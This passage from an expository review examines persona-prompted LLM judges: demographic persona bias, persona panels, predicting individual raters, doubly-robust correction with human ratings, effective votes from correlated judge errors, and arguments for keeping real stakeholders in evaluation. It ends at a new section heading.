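The measure of fit compares this set of probabilities with the group's actual spread of ratings. It starts from the earth mover's distance, which is the share of ratings that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps they would travel:

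fit = 1 − distance / 4

A fit of 1 means that the two distributions are identical, and 0 means that they sit at opposite ends of the scale. One Reddit comment, an angry remark about laws on women's bodies, shows why the researchers did not just compare averages. Two men chose the second point on the offensiveness scale and two chose the third. Of four women, two chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle and one chose "very offensive". The averages are identical, but the fit between the men and the women is only 0.75. Given the profile of a woman, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model predicted nearly unanimous ratings instead of divided ones, with 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and almost nothing on the upper half of the scale.

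With no description, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best. Adding a description improved the fit for 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, the kind designers normally use as judges, it helped five, made no difference to two and hurt five.

The average for the instruction-tuned models was close to zero because the fit improved for White annotators, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree, but worsened for Black and Asian annotators, women, and people with a graduate degree. Results were worst on the offensiveness task, where telling the judge to answer as a Black annotator lowered the fit with Black annotators by 0.074, equivalent to moving every rating about 0.3 of a step further from theirs. The largest loss in the study was 0.087, for Black women on the same task.

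Occhipinti and colleagues also compared the direction of the shift with the real difference between the groups. The next table shows this comparison for offensiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

| Group | How the group differs from the human average | Shift that the profile causes in instruction-tuned judges |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
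| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

The prompt shifted the judge's ratings in the right direction and by roughly the right amount for White annotators, but it exaggerated a real difference by about half for Black annotators. The women in the data rated offensiveness almost exactly as everyone else did, yet the judge gave ratings as if women were more easily offended. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profile activates a stereotype.

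Even an improvement in fit can be accidental. The judges generally rated emails as less polite than people did, averaging 0.38 against 0.58. Most profiles improved the fit simply by raising the ratings. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the judges in the direction that the group actually differed from the average. For example, Asian annotators found the emails less polite than average, but the Asian profile made the judges rate them as more polite.

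Larger models fitted people better overall, but size was almost uncorrelated with how much a profile helped (0.016). A designer therefore can't assume that a profile will help a bigger model more, at least within the sizes tested.

The evidence has weak points. Each text had about six ratings, so a group's distribution on a single text often comes from only one or two people, although the averages draw on thousands of texts. The education results also don't fit well with the paper's summary that prompting helps majorities and hurts minorities, since prompting hurt people with graduate degrees and helped people with a high-school education. Rating a tweet for intimacy is also quite different from judging a discharge page.

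The results for separate groups may also depend on the wording of the profile, because they all come from one prompt template, and Lutz and colleagues showed that the format matters. A designer who finds that a "Black woman" persona fits badly has tested only one way of describing her. A later section covers the same question of fit for occupational personas.

### When a biased model beats a few raters

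The alternative to a flawed persona is often a few real people, whose ratings can also be misleading. *From Fallback to Frontline*, by Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), examines when language models can be better annotators of human perspectives. Some arithmetic shows how this could happen, at least when estimating a group's average score.

Suppose that patients' readability scores for a page have a standard deviation of 1 point. The average of n randomly chosen patients then has an expected squared error of 1/n, which is 0.25 for four patients. A persona whose score is always 0.3 points too high has a squared error of only 0.09, so it estimates the true patient average better than four patients do. It takes twelve patients to bring the expected error of the human average below that, to about 0.083.

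The comparison depends on the size of the persona's bias, which the designer can't know without human ratings. The findings of Occhipinti and colleagues suggest that the bias will vary between groups, and that the model may be least accurate for the groups with the fewest raters. Averaging over many items doesn't remove the bias. If the developers score 200 pages and recruit fresh patients for each, the patients' random errors largely cancel out in the overall average, but a persona that scores every page 0.3 points too high produces an average that is 0.3 points too high. An accurate average also doesn't show how much patients differ, so a persona can estimate the mean better than four patients and still not reveal that one of them couldn't follow the page.

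### Personas with a bank of answers

If a short label makes the model rely too much on stereotype, a designer can describe the persona in more detail. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond a Single Judge* to evaluate interfaces, such as dashboards and sign-up forms, that a language model generates from a written request. Their system, the Evidence-Grounded, Social-Weighted Persona Panel (ESPP), works in four stages.

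The first stage creates a pool of 1,000 personas. Each scores low, medium or high on each of five standard personality traits and has a thinking style, an age, an occupation and a level of experience with technology. Each also has answers to questions about the qualities the panel will rate. For every request, the system selects five personas, including one pair with similar traits and one pair with very different ones. The same five personas judge every model's version of the interface, so a difference between two models' scores can't come from a change of judges.

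Next, each persona rates a screenshot from 1 to 5 on understanding, trust, usability, control and transparency. The prompt includes the persona's earlier answers on the relevant quality and an instruction to stay consistent with them. Without these answers, a model can justify almost any score as one a "disagreeable" user might give.

In the third stage, the personas read one another's ratings and reasons and may revise their own. Their willingness to do so depends on two traits:

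receptivity = minimum + (a + n) / 4 × (maximum − minimum)

Here a is agreeableness and n is neuroticism, each scored 0, 1 or 2. A persona with high agreeableness and medium neuroticism would be three-quarters of the way up the range. The prompt expresses this in words rather than as a number. It also tells the persona to respond only to arguments about its own stated concerns, which can change its mind even when the gap in scores is wide.

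The last stage takes a weighted average. Each persona's weight is proportional to 1 + 0.5e + 0.5r, where e is its expertise and r is how well it represents the interface's likely users, both between 0 and 1. The most qualified persona can therefore count for at most twice as much as the least qualified, and no persona in a panel of five can have more than a third of the total weight.

The researchers tested ESPP on 7,000 screenshots, made by 14 models from 500 requests. Five people rated each screenshot, and their average rating was the target. Claude Opus 4.6 did all the automated judging.

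| Judging method | Pearson correlation with the human average | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, no persona | 0.716 | 0.435 |
| Five differently worded prompts, no personas | 0.789 | 0.277 |
| Five personas without answer banks or discussion | 0.811 | 0.196 |
| Five personas with answer banks, no discussion | 0.891 | 0.121 |
| Full ESPP | 0.922 | 0.110 |

Persona descriptions alone raised the correlation by only 0.022 over five reworded prompts. The answer banks added another 0.080, and discussion and weighting together added 0.031. This supports the idea that a persona needs more than a label. However, the answer banks account for a little under half of the 0.175 gap between the single judge and the panel without discussion, not most of it, as the paper claims.

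The word "evidence" in the system's name is also too strong, because the answers were written earlier by a model playing the synthetic personas, not by real users. The answers may help by making each persona more consistent and more distinct from the others, but that would not make it more like any particular person.

Matching the average of five people is also an easier test than matching different kinds of people. Wu, Luo and colleagues report that personas with high and low technical literacy ranked the 14 models quite similarly overall (a rank correlation of 0.846) but less so on control (0.70). They describe this as real disagreement between groups of users, but the comparison included only simulated users. Since the judges in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* showed a difference between men and women that the human ratings did not, a gap between simulated groups should be checked with people before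 anyone redesigns an interface because of it.

### Predicting one rater at a time

A persona can instead be based on a real person's past judgments, as the jurors in jury learning are. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gave a model examples of one evaluator's earlier judgments and asked it to predict that evaluator's next one.

Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot responses and marked one as better or the two as equal. They judged helpfulness in one task and harmlessness in the other, with 21 annotators per task making 100 judgments each. Software logged their clicks, scrolling and pauses as they worked. Afterwards they watched a replay of their own session and explained their reasoning aloud.

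For each evaluator, the researchers set aside 60 judgments for testing and drew prompt examples from the other 40. Each prompt contained one, two, four or eight examples, with or without the activity log and the spoken reasoning. The model first predicted whether the evaluator would have a preference and, if so, which response they would prefer. The researchers tested four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Newer systems have since overtaken all four.

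Averaged over all 64 combinations of model and prompt, the examples raised accuracy from 45.2% to 48.0% on harmlessness and from 49.6% to 51.0% on helpfulness. The spoken reasoning helped most, but it took about five minutes per item to collect, compared with less than a minute for the judgment itself. The activity logs tended to make predictions worse. The best all-round setting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and reasoning, reached 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness.

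Part of these gains comes from using each evaluator's own examples. When the researchers swapped in examples from other evaluators, accuracy fell by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. But always predicting the label an evaluator uses most often, without reading the item, does nearly as well and takes much less compute.

| Predictor | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The commonest label among all evaluators | 45.1% | 34.3% |
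| The evaluator's own commonest label | 50.2% | 46.4% |
| PersonaJudge, average of all settings | 49.0% | 52.7% |
| The majority label of the item's three evaluators | 79.8% | 76.7% |

(These figures leave out items on which all three evaluators disagreed, so they differ slightly from the averages above.)

PersonaJudge did slightly worse on harmlessness than a predictor that always gives the evaluator's most common label, and 6.3 points better on helpfulness. Neither difference was statistically significant on the full set of items. The best setting beat this predictor by a clear margin on both tasks, but the researchers chose it from 64 using the same test items, which tends to inflate the best score. The score in the table's last row is also inflated, because each evaluator's own label is one of the three that make up the majority.

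Group forecasts have the most trouble when an evaluator departs from the majority, which happened on 20.2% of harmlessness items and 23.3% of helpfulness items. He and colleagues point out that a prediction based on the majority gets all of these wrong by definition, while PersonaJudge got 36.7% and 36.0% of them right. That is only modestly better than the 33.3% expected from guessing at random among three labels. The model did depart from the majority more often on items where the evaluator did, which is some sign of a real individual signal.

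Much of the difficulty came from neutral judgments. People called the two responses equally harmless 43.9% of the time, while models given no examples did so about 2% of the time or less. A panel built from such models will tend to sound more decided than the people it represents, as did the patient personas that Ma and colleagues tested.

### Correcting personas with human ratings

None of these personas is accurate enough to replace the people it represents, but a designer who has some human ratings can use them to correct the personas. However, the available raters often differ from the people the personas represent. Volunteers may be younger than the patients who will receive a discharge page, and those who find the page hardest to read may give up before rating it.

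Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine two partial remedies. The first is a model that predicts human ratings from the persona's score, the rater's characteristics and the content. The second is a set of weights that makes the available raters count in proportion to the target population. Their estimate of the average rating is

estimate = average predicted rating in the target population + average of [weight × (actual rating − predicted rating)] among the available raters

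In an invented example, 40% of the patients who will receive the page are under 70 and 60% are 70 or older. Ten volunteers rate its readability. The eight under 70 each give it 4 and the two older volunteers each give it 3, so the plain average is 3.8. If volunteers in each age group rate the page as patients in that group would, the average across patients would be 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.4.

The prediction model's personas rate too generously, especially the older ones. It predicts 4.2 for younger patients and 3.8 for older ones, so its average for the target population is 0.4 × 4.2 + 0.6 × 3.8 = 3.96.

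Next come the weights. Younger people make up 40% of the patients but 80% of the volunteers, so each younger volunteer gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Each older volunteer gets 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. The predictions were 0.2 too high for the younger volunteers and 0.8 too high for the older ones, which makes the correction

[8 × 0.5 × (−0.2) + 2 × 3 × (−0.8)] / 10 = −0.56

The final estimate is 3.96 − 0.56 = 3.4, which is correct even though the personas were wrong.

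The estimate would also be correct if the predictions were right and the weights wrong. With predictions of 4 and 3, there would be no errors to weight, so the estimate would be 3.4 whatever the weights were. This is why statisticians call the method doubly robust. It fails if both parts are wrong. For example, using the generous predictions and giving every volunteer a weight of 1 produces 3.64 instead of 3.4.

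Raters who drop out also change the weights. If only half of the older volunteers finished the task, each of those who did would count double. In practice, the designer has to estimate both the predictions and the weights from data. The formal condition is that the product of their errors shrinks faster than 1/√N as the target sample size N grows. A good persona makes this condition easier to meet by making the predictions more accurate, but the method can still work with a poor one.

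Guerdan and colleagues tested the estimator on three datasets, one of which, DICES, contains real people's ratings of how harmful chatbot conversations were. They made most of the persona scores by adding controlled errors to the human ratings. On DICES, averaged over the test conditions, the estimator's 95% confidence intervals contained the true average 86% of the time, rather than the intended 95%. An existing method also combines human and automated ratings but assumes that the raters are a random sample of the target population. Its intervals contained the true average 40% of the time, and intervals based on persona scores alone never did. The new estimator also did better than the existing method when the persona scores came from real models, whose correlations with human ratings were as low as 0.23.

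The method assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics rate the same content in the same way, whether they are in the available sample or the target population. Computation cannot check this assumption. In the example, the two older volunteers have to judge like older patients. If they are retired teachers in good health and the weights account only for age, the estimate will be too high. The method also needs some ratings from every important group, because weighting cannot make up for a group with no raters. Guerdan and colleagues give designers a reason to recruit a few people from each group rather than many from the easiest one to reach.

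### Replacing humans as a change of panel

So far the test of a persona has been whether its scores match those of real people. Kang (2026), in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, uses a weaker test. Developers often use a panel's scores to improve a system step by step, and Kang asks when they could replace human judges with personas and change only who is judging. Kang compares this to moving the same survey from New York to Jakarta, where the scores may well change but the rules stay the same.

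Kang proves that this holds if and only if two conditions are met:

- The procedure that improves the system sees only the panel's combined score. It does not see individual scores, reasons or the identities of the judges.
- The score depends only on what the developers submit. It does not depend on who made the submission, how they made it or what they submitted before.

The discharge panel breaks the first condition once the developers read the clinician's comment about ibuprofen and revise the page to satisfy it. That may be sensible, but the developers are then responding to a particular simulated clinician, so Kang's equivalence no longer applies. A judge breaks the second condition if it raises or lowers the page's score because of which company's model wrote it.

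Neither condition requires the personas to be accurate. If a judge model gives long answers higher scores, its score still depends only on the text, so a panel with that bias can satisfy both conditions perfectly. Kang's result is therefore of limited use for forecasting what patients would say. It guarantees that the personas behave like some panel, but not that any real patients resemble that panel. A later section discusses the separate question of whether such a panel may properly stand in for patients.

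Kang also works out how many persona ratings a developer needs to tell two versions of a system apart. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the smallest difference worth detecting is Δ, the number of ratings for each version should be at least

L = (4σ² / Δ²) × ln(1/δ)

where δ is the acceptable chance of putting the two versions in the wrong order. To detect a difference of 0.2 points when σ is 1, with a 5% chance of error, the developer needs about 300 ratings for each version. More ratings make the comparison more precise, but they only bring the result closer to the personas' own average, wherever that lies in relation to the human one. The formula also assumes that the ratings are independent, which is hard to guarantee when one backbone model plays all 300 personas.

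## The case for varying the model instead of the persona

Ratings from a single backbone model are hard to treat as independent because a gap in the model's knowledge can affect every persona it plays. If a model hasn't learned that ibuprofen can worsen heart failure, telling it to play a carer won't supply that fact. On this view, a designer who wants independent judgments should vary the models, or the evidence given to them, before writing more personas.

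### The effective number of votes

The cost of shared mistakes depends on how strongly the judges' errors correlate. Suppose that k judges score an item, that each judge's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges have correlation r. In the sum of the errors, each judge contributes σ² to the variance, and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs contributes rσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the panel's average error:

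variance = (σ² / k) × (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average of n independent judges would have an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of independent judges that would be as precise as the panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the correlation r is 0, a panel of k judges is worth k independent votes, and if r is 1, it is worth one. As k grows, this number approaches 1/r, so with a correlation of 0.5, a panel of any size is worth at most two independent votes.

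The formula comes from survey statistics. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine language models from seven developers. Each model labelled the same 1,000 items, and Kohli recorded which ones it got wrong. Across the 36 pairs of models, the errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18 votes

At that correlation, even an endless supply of models would be worth less than 2.6.

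A designer choosing between more models and more prompts needs to know how strongly the judges' errors correlate in each case. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports both correlations for a panel that checked labels in an online product catalogue. The judges read a product description and decided whether a stated attribute, such as the colour silver, was correct, incorrect or impossible to tell. There were 21 judges, made from seven models with three prompts each. One prompt gave plain instructions, one added examples, and one assigned a role with detailed guidelines. The errors of two prompts on the same model had an average correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for two different models.

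| Panel | Correlation of errors | Votes from five judges | Votes from unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, different prompts | 0.53 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Different models | 0.34 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

At these correlations, four different models are worth more than any number of prompts on one model.

Varying the model also raised accuracy more than varying the prompt. A single judge was right 88.0% of the time on average, one model with three prompts 89.9%, and three models with one prompt each 91.8%. The full panel reached 95.2%, about three points above its best member. These accuracies are somewhat inflated because the reference labels depended partly on the panel. An expert decided the 11.1% of cases in which the panel contradicted the original label, and the researchers accepted the rest. However, an audit of 400 accepted cases found only 3% wrong.

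The three prompts were not stakeholder personas, so 0.53 is only a stand-in for the correlation between personas such as a patient and a carer. D3's jurors, who voted alike 89.5% of the time, provide a rough check. If each juror chooses between two answers and is right with probability p, the correlation of their errors is 1 − 0.105 / (2p(1 − p)), where 0.105 is the rate of disagreement. The correlation is 0.72 if p is 75% and 0.59 if p is 85%. At those correlations, the five jurors were worth between 1.3 and 1.5 independent votes, slightly fewer than the first row of the table suggests.

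### Nine models and their shared mistakes

Three of Kohli's four tasks test natural language inference. In two of them (MNLI and SNLI), the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third (AlphaNLI), it picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. These datasets suit the question because 100 people had labelled each item, and Kohli took their most common label as the right answer. The fourth task, RewardBench, is closer to an LLM judge's usual work of choosing the better of two chatbot answers.

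| Task | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column shows a simulated panel in which each judge kept its own error rates, including higher rates on difficult items, but erred independently of the others. The real panel fell 7 to 22 points short of the simulated one.

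On three tasks, the best single judge also beat the panel. But a developer can't always tell which judge is best, because that requires knowing the right answers. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so a developer who picked one at random would have done worse than the panel on average.

All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and that label was wrong on 9.1% of them. If the judges had been independent, it would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Giving the more accurate judges more weight barely helped. On one task, the best stable method closed only about a tenth of the gap between the panel and the prediction for independent judges.

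Kohli also reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and raised the temperature. The number of effective votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. It fell to 1.94 when the judges reasoned step by step first. But Kohli applied each change to all nine judges, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when judges on one panel have different prompts. Kohli names persona prompts among the changes that might alter the correlations.

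The same data also weaken the case for simply mixing models from different developers. The three most correlated pairs all came from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.603. Pairs from the same developer had an average correlation only 0.047 higher than pairs from different ones. A panel of the best model from each of the seven developers was worth 1.93 independent votes, fewer than the average panel of seven drawn from the same nine models (2.09). The strongest models tended to fail on the same hard items. Choosing different developers therefore doesn't guarantee different errors, and a designer has to measure the errors on items with known answers. Several of these models now have successors, whose correlations may differ.

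### Why 32 judges need more than one effective size

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the three inference tasks with 32 models. By Kohli's measure, the larger panel was still worth only about two votes. But Li and colleagues point out that counting errors discards information about how people disagree. If 60% of people choose the first label, 30% the second and 10% the third, a judge that picks the second label and a judge that picks the third are both counted as wrong, although three times as many people chose the second label as the third.

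Their second measure keeps the whole distribution. It compares the panel's share of votes for each label with the human share and adds up the squared differences. It then asks how many randomly chosen people would come equally close on average:

effective size = (1 − sum of squared human shares) / (squared difference between panel and people)

For a whole dataset, the researchers average the numerator and the denominator over all items before dividing. In the example, the numerator is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54. If all 32 models choose the first label, the squared difference is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26, so the panel is worth 0.54 / 0.26, or about 2.1 people. Every judge chose the majority label, but the panel describes the spread of human opinion only about as well as two people chosen at random.

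The third measure, spectral size, describes how varied the judges' departures from the human distribution are. Its formula is the one for effective votes, with r replaced by the average squared similarity between two judges' departures. Li and colleagues again convert the result into a number of randomly chosen people. Because squaring removes the sign, the measure is the same whether two judges' departures cancel out or add up. It also doesn't depend on how large the departures are. A panel can therefore become more varied and less accurate at once. In one constructed case with four judges, the variety rose by 14% and the squared error by 25%.

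| What the measure compares | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors against the majority label | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| Distance from the human distribution | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 | 1.49 |
| Variety of the departures | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 | 2.84 |

The same 32 judges on AlphaNLI are worth 2.0, 3.4 or 6.5 depending on the measure, so a claim about a panel's size means little unless the measure is stated. The second row is the relevant one for predicting how people's opinions divide. Li and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would raise that row's three inference figures only to between 2.4 and 4.0.

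The last column matters most for stakeholder panels because it covers judgments of toxicity, which are partly a matter of values. A different set of 32 models judged 1,000 online comments, each with at least 50 human ratings, and the panel was worth about one and a half people.

Li and colleagues also searched all possible sets of five or seven of their models for better panels. The most accurate individual models never made the best panel. Replacing one or two of them with models ranked 15th or lower raised the spectral size by 25% to 56% and the accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Li and colleagues chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains may shrink on new ones. Still, the result supports choosing models by how their errors combine, rather than by brand or individual accuracy.

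Different answers from a reworded prompt don't prove that the errors are independent. Li and colleagues showed models the same answer options in a different order, and some of their labels changed. Random changes would have made each reordered judge less similar to the rest of the panel. In 37 of 91 comparisons the judge became more similar, and in 86 it stayed more similar than random changes would have left it. The design can't separate the effect of the order from ordinary variation between runs.

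### What happens when only the persona changes

Two studies changed the persona and kept the model fixed. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, as judges. Each judge received a question, the reference answer and a student model's solution, and decided whether the solution was correct. Five of the judges did this under six personas (Strict, Lenient, Industry, Logic, Safety and Helpfulness), and each made 64,824 judgments per persona.

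With one-word verdicts, the accuracy of the strongest judges hardly changed across the six personas, varying by 0.08 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and 0.55 for Phi-4. The weaker LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy varied by 10.49 points, almost entirely because the Lenient persona cut it from 86.8% to 76.6%. Laddha and colleagues suggest that the lenient instruction led the weaker model to accept wrong answers. Reasoning before the verdict made some judges more sensitive to the persona. Phi-4-mini's accuracy range grew from about 1 point to 11.74, as the Strict persona led it to reject correct solutions.

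Personas therefore had little effect on the good judges, and where they had a large effect, it was mostly harmful. But these personas were attitudes rather than stakeholders, and a point of view has little effect on a judge that can see the right answer. Verdicts may also have changed even where accuracy was stable, because a persona could correct some mistakes and introduce as many others.

Mixing models did no better here. The best of ten three-model juries, drawn from the five most accurate judges, scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for Phi-4 alone.

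*Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with more room for interpretation, grading how relevant a document is to a search query. It compares a standard prompt with five roles on six models. Four of the roles are someone who shares the searcher's interests, an expert in the field, someone who checks evidence and a professional search-quality rater. The fifth is deliberately unsuitable, such as a designer of nightclub interiors for the query "should teachers notify parents about state testing?"

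For most models, assigning a role made the grades somewhat stricter or more generous than under the standard prompt but seldom reversed a verdict. The two smallest models were much less stable, and GPT-4o was an exception among the large ones, with clear shifts on the longer, more open-ended queries. When Mohtadi and colleagues used the grades to rank search systems, the large models mostly reproduced the ranking from human grades whatever the role, but LLaMA-3.1-8B did not. On the shorter queries, its agreement with the human ranking (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order) was 0.90 with the standard prompt and between 0.63 and 0.85 with a role.

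The results for the unsuitable role are the hardest to reconcile with choosing personas by expertise. One version of that role brought Qwen2.5-72B closer to the human grades on 74% of the shorter queries, compared with 63% for the matching domain expert. The average improvement was small in both cases. If an irrelevant persona helps at least as much as a relevant one, the benefit probably doesn't come from the expertise in its description.

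Mohtadi and colleagues regard relevance as inherently subjective, and they use personas to find out which evaluations depend on the judge's perspective, rather than to produce better grades. Their design also limited what expertise could add, because every role read the same summary of about 80 tokens, and an expert persona can't notice a weak source that the summary leaves out.

### Mixing models and dividing the evidence

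Debate between personas may not expose the errors that separate votes leave in place. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*) compared five debate systems, including ChatEval, with a single model told to think step by step. The comparison covered 36 settings, combining four models with nine benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. No debate system did significantly better than the single model in more than 20% of the settings.

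Asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, with no roles or discussion, did better than debate in most cases. Repetition removes errors that vary by chance from one run to the next. A panel of personas should therefore be compared with the same number of repeated runs, or the designer may credit the roles with a gain that repetition alone would have produced.

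Zhang and colleagues argue that productive discussion depends on differences in knowledge and experience, which agents built on the same model lack. They modified five multi-agent systems so that each agent picked a model at random from a varied set, and all five improved. This directly supports varying the model, although the benchmarks tested answering questions rather than judging other people's answers.

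Different models can still make the same mistake if they read the same material. In *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, an essay on cheap machine evaluation, Hill (2026) argues that evaluations can share evidence and criteria as well as errors, so adding more of them may not provide more independent grounds for a decision. In the discharge example, five models from five developers would all miss the ibuprofen omission if they saw only the page, while one model with the ward notes could find it. Supplying another document would therefore help more with that fault than adding another model or persona.

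Dividing the evidence among judges may also explain why some personas on a single backbone help. In the interface study described earlier, the banks of answers, which gave each judge different text to work from, helped much more than the bare persona descriptions.

### Errors and legitimate disagreement

The formula for effective votes only works when there is a right answer, because r is a correlation between errors. Most of the tasks above have one, such as checking whether a student's solution is correct or whether a product description supports the colour silver. But a stakeholder panel often judges questions that have no single right answer. When the invented clinician gave the discharge page a 2 and the patient gave it a 4, neither was necessarily wrong, because the clinician was concerned about a missing warning and the patient about whether he could follow the text.

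Treating one verdict as correct can make faithful personas look redundant. Suppose a hospital takes the majority verdict of a mixed group of raters as the right answer. Most of the raters are clinicians, and they accept four pages that real patients and carers both reject. A patient persona and a carer persona that matched their groups perfectly would both be "wrong" on exactly those four pages. Their errors would have a correlation of 1, so the formula would count them as a single vote. The hospital could raise the count by replacing the carer persona with a judge that tosses a coin, because random errors are independent. A high number of effective votes therefore indicates a good panel only if the judges are also accurate and accuracy is meaningful for the question being judged.

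Agreement is equally ambiguous. If a clinician persona and a patient persona both score a page at 4 when real patients would score it at 2, the panel has reached a consensus by leaving out the patients' view, and no calculation from the panel's scores would reveal this.

Kohli's data contain some of this ambiguity. All nine models missed the majority label on 51 of the MNLI items. On 22 of these, fewer than half of the 100 people had chosen that label, and across all 51, an average of 35% of people had given the panel's "wrong" answer. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels independently at random from the human responses, yet the formula gave these panels only 4.0 to 5.8 votes. On contested items, several people disagree with the majority at once without sharing a flaw in their reasoning.

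On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models still had only 2.67 effective votes, so legitimate disagreement can't explain most of the overlap. The language models also had roughly half as many effective votes as the simulated people.

The distribution measure used by Li and colleagues partly addresses the difficulty. They write that variation among human labels "need not be removable noise", and their target includes minority answers. But the measure pools everyone into one distribution for each item. If clinicians reject a page and an equal number of patients accept it, a panel whose clinician persona accepts the page and whose patient persona rejects it would match the 50–50 split perfectly while reversing both groups' views. To detect this, the designer needs separate ratings from each group.

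How much of the objection remains depends on the question the panel has to answer. Some questions are matters of fact, such as whether the dose is right, whether the page leaves out a warning or whether the phone number works. If three personas on one model all pass the page on these questions, their agreement is closer to one confirmation than to three, so the designer should use other models, other documents or a program that checks the records.

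On matters of value, correlated scores aren't a problem in themselves, but using the same model for every persona still is. That model generates every group's supposed opinions, so a tendency to score generously or to stereotype groups can distort several personas' scores at once. Disagreement between the personas doesn't rule this out, because a model can produce false differences between groups as well as miss real ones.

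A designer can partly separate the effect of the role from that of the model by running every persona on at least two models. Suppose model A gives the page a 2 as the clinician and a 4 as the patient, while model B gives it a 2 in both roles. The patient's higher score then can't be due to the role alone. If both models produced the same gap, it would be less likely to be a quirk of one model, though both could still share a stereotype of patients. The extra runs need not be expensive, since Scarinci and colleagues paid about 2.3 cents per product for all 21 judges. But the comparison can't show which model's patient is closer to real patients.

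## The case for keeping real stakeholders in the evaluation

Some critics of simulated participants would tell the developers to ask real patients even if a persona gave every discharge page exactly the score a real patient would give. In their view, a real stakeholder does more in an evaluation than supply a score.

Part of their case concerns standing. The page will affect what the man does with his tablets, so he has a claim to be consulted, even if his answer is predictable. Another part concerns the power to contest or refuse the evaluation. The developers want a score from 1 to 5, but the daughter might reply that no page is good enough and that a nurse should phone her father on his first day home, or she might decline to take part. The rest concerns knowledge that nobody has written down. She may know that her father keeps a large box of ibuprofen in a kitchen drawer, which appears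 in no ward note or training text.

### Practical obstacles and conflicts of principle

In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants with language models, of which 13 were papers or technical reports and three were commercial products. Four concerned AI development, where models take over work such as labelling data and rating text, so the review covers LLM judges as well as simulated interviewees. The reasons given for substitution included speed or scale (14 proposals), cost (eight), more diverse data (eight), and protecting people from harmful or distressing work (six).

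The review separates two kinds of objection. Practical obstacles include invented facts, poor simulation of minority opinions, and the lack of reaction times, facial expressions and other nonverbal evidence. Models also reflect the attitudes of the period their training data comes from. A model trained on pre-2018 data, for example, would not predict how social media users' privacy concerns shifted that year. Agnew and colleagues accept that technical progress may remove all these obstacles.

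They argue that no improvement in models can remove the conflict between substitution and three values, which they call representation, inclusion and understanding.

Representation means making people's interests present in a decision and responding when those interests change. A model trained on text that patients once wrote represents them only weakly, because they have no way to correct it. The strength of this objection depends more on the set-up than Agnew and colleagues suggest. A hospital could ask a group of patients to review a persona's output every month and rewrite its prompt. This would make the persona more responsive, but by bringing real patients back into the evaluation.

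Including real stakeholders means sharing power with them. Even someone who labels data for a fee can withhold answers, leave, complain, or report unethical conduct to a regulator or journalist. Replacing that person with a persona transfers this power to the developers. Agnew and colleagues consider this especially troubling when the simulated people belong to groups that researchers have historically excluded or exploited.

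How much power stakeholders lose depends on which of them the persona replaces. A crowd worker who scores 200 pages can quit but usually can't change the scoring guide, and Agnew and colleagues also criticise projects that call such shallow involvement participation. A patient committee that can stop a release would lose far more power if a persona replaced it.

Understanding, the last of the three values, depends on what the paper calls "trading places". In its thought experiment, a researcher is testing two website designs when an alien appears, nudges the mouse and registers a preference of 2 on a seven-point scale. The score looks like everyone else's, but the researcher has no reason to think that a preference produced it. With a human participant, the researcher can assume that someone else in the same seat would experience something similar. Language models are less foreign than the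 alien because they learn from human text, but Agnew and colleagues think the assumption is still weak for them. The developers of the discharge page would have this problem if they wanted to know why a simulated patient gave the page a 4.

### What interviewers found when they questioned personas

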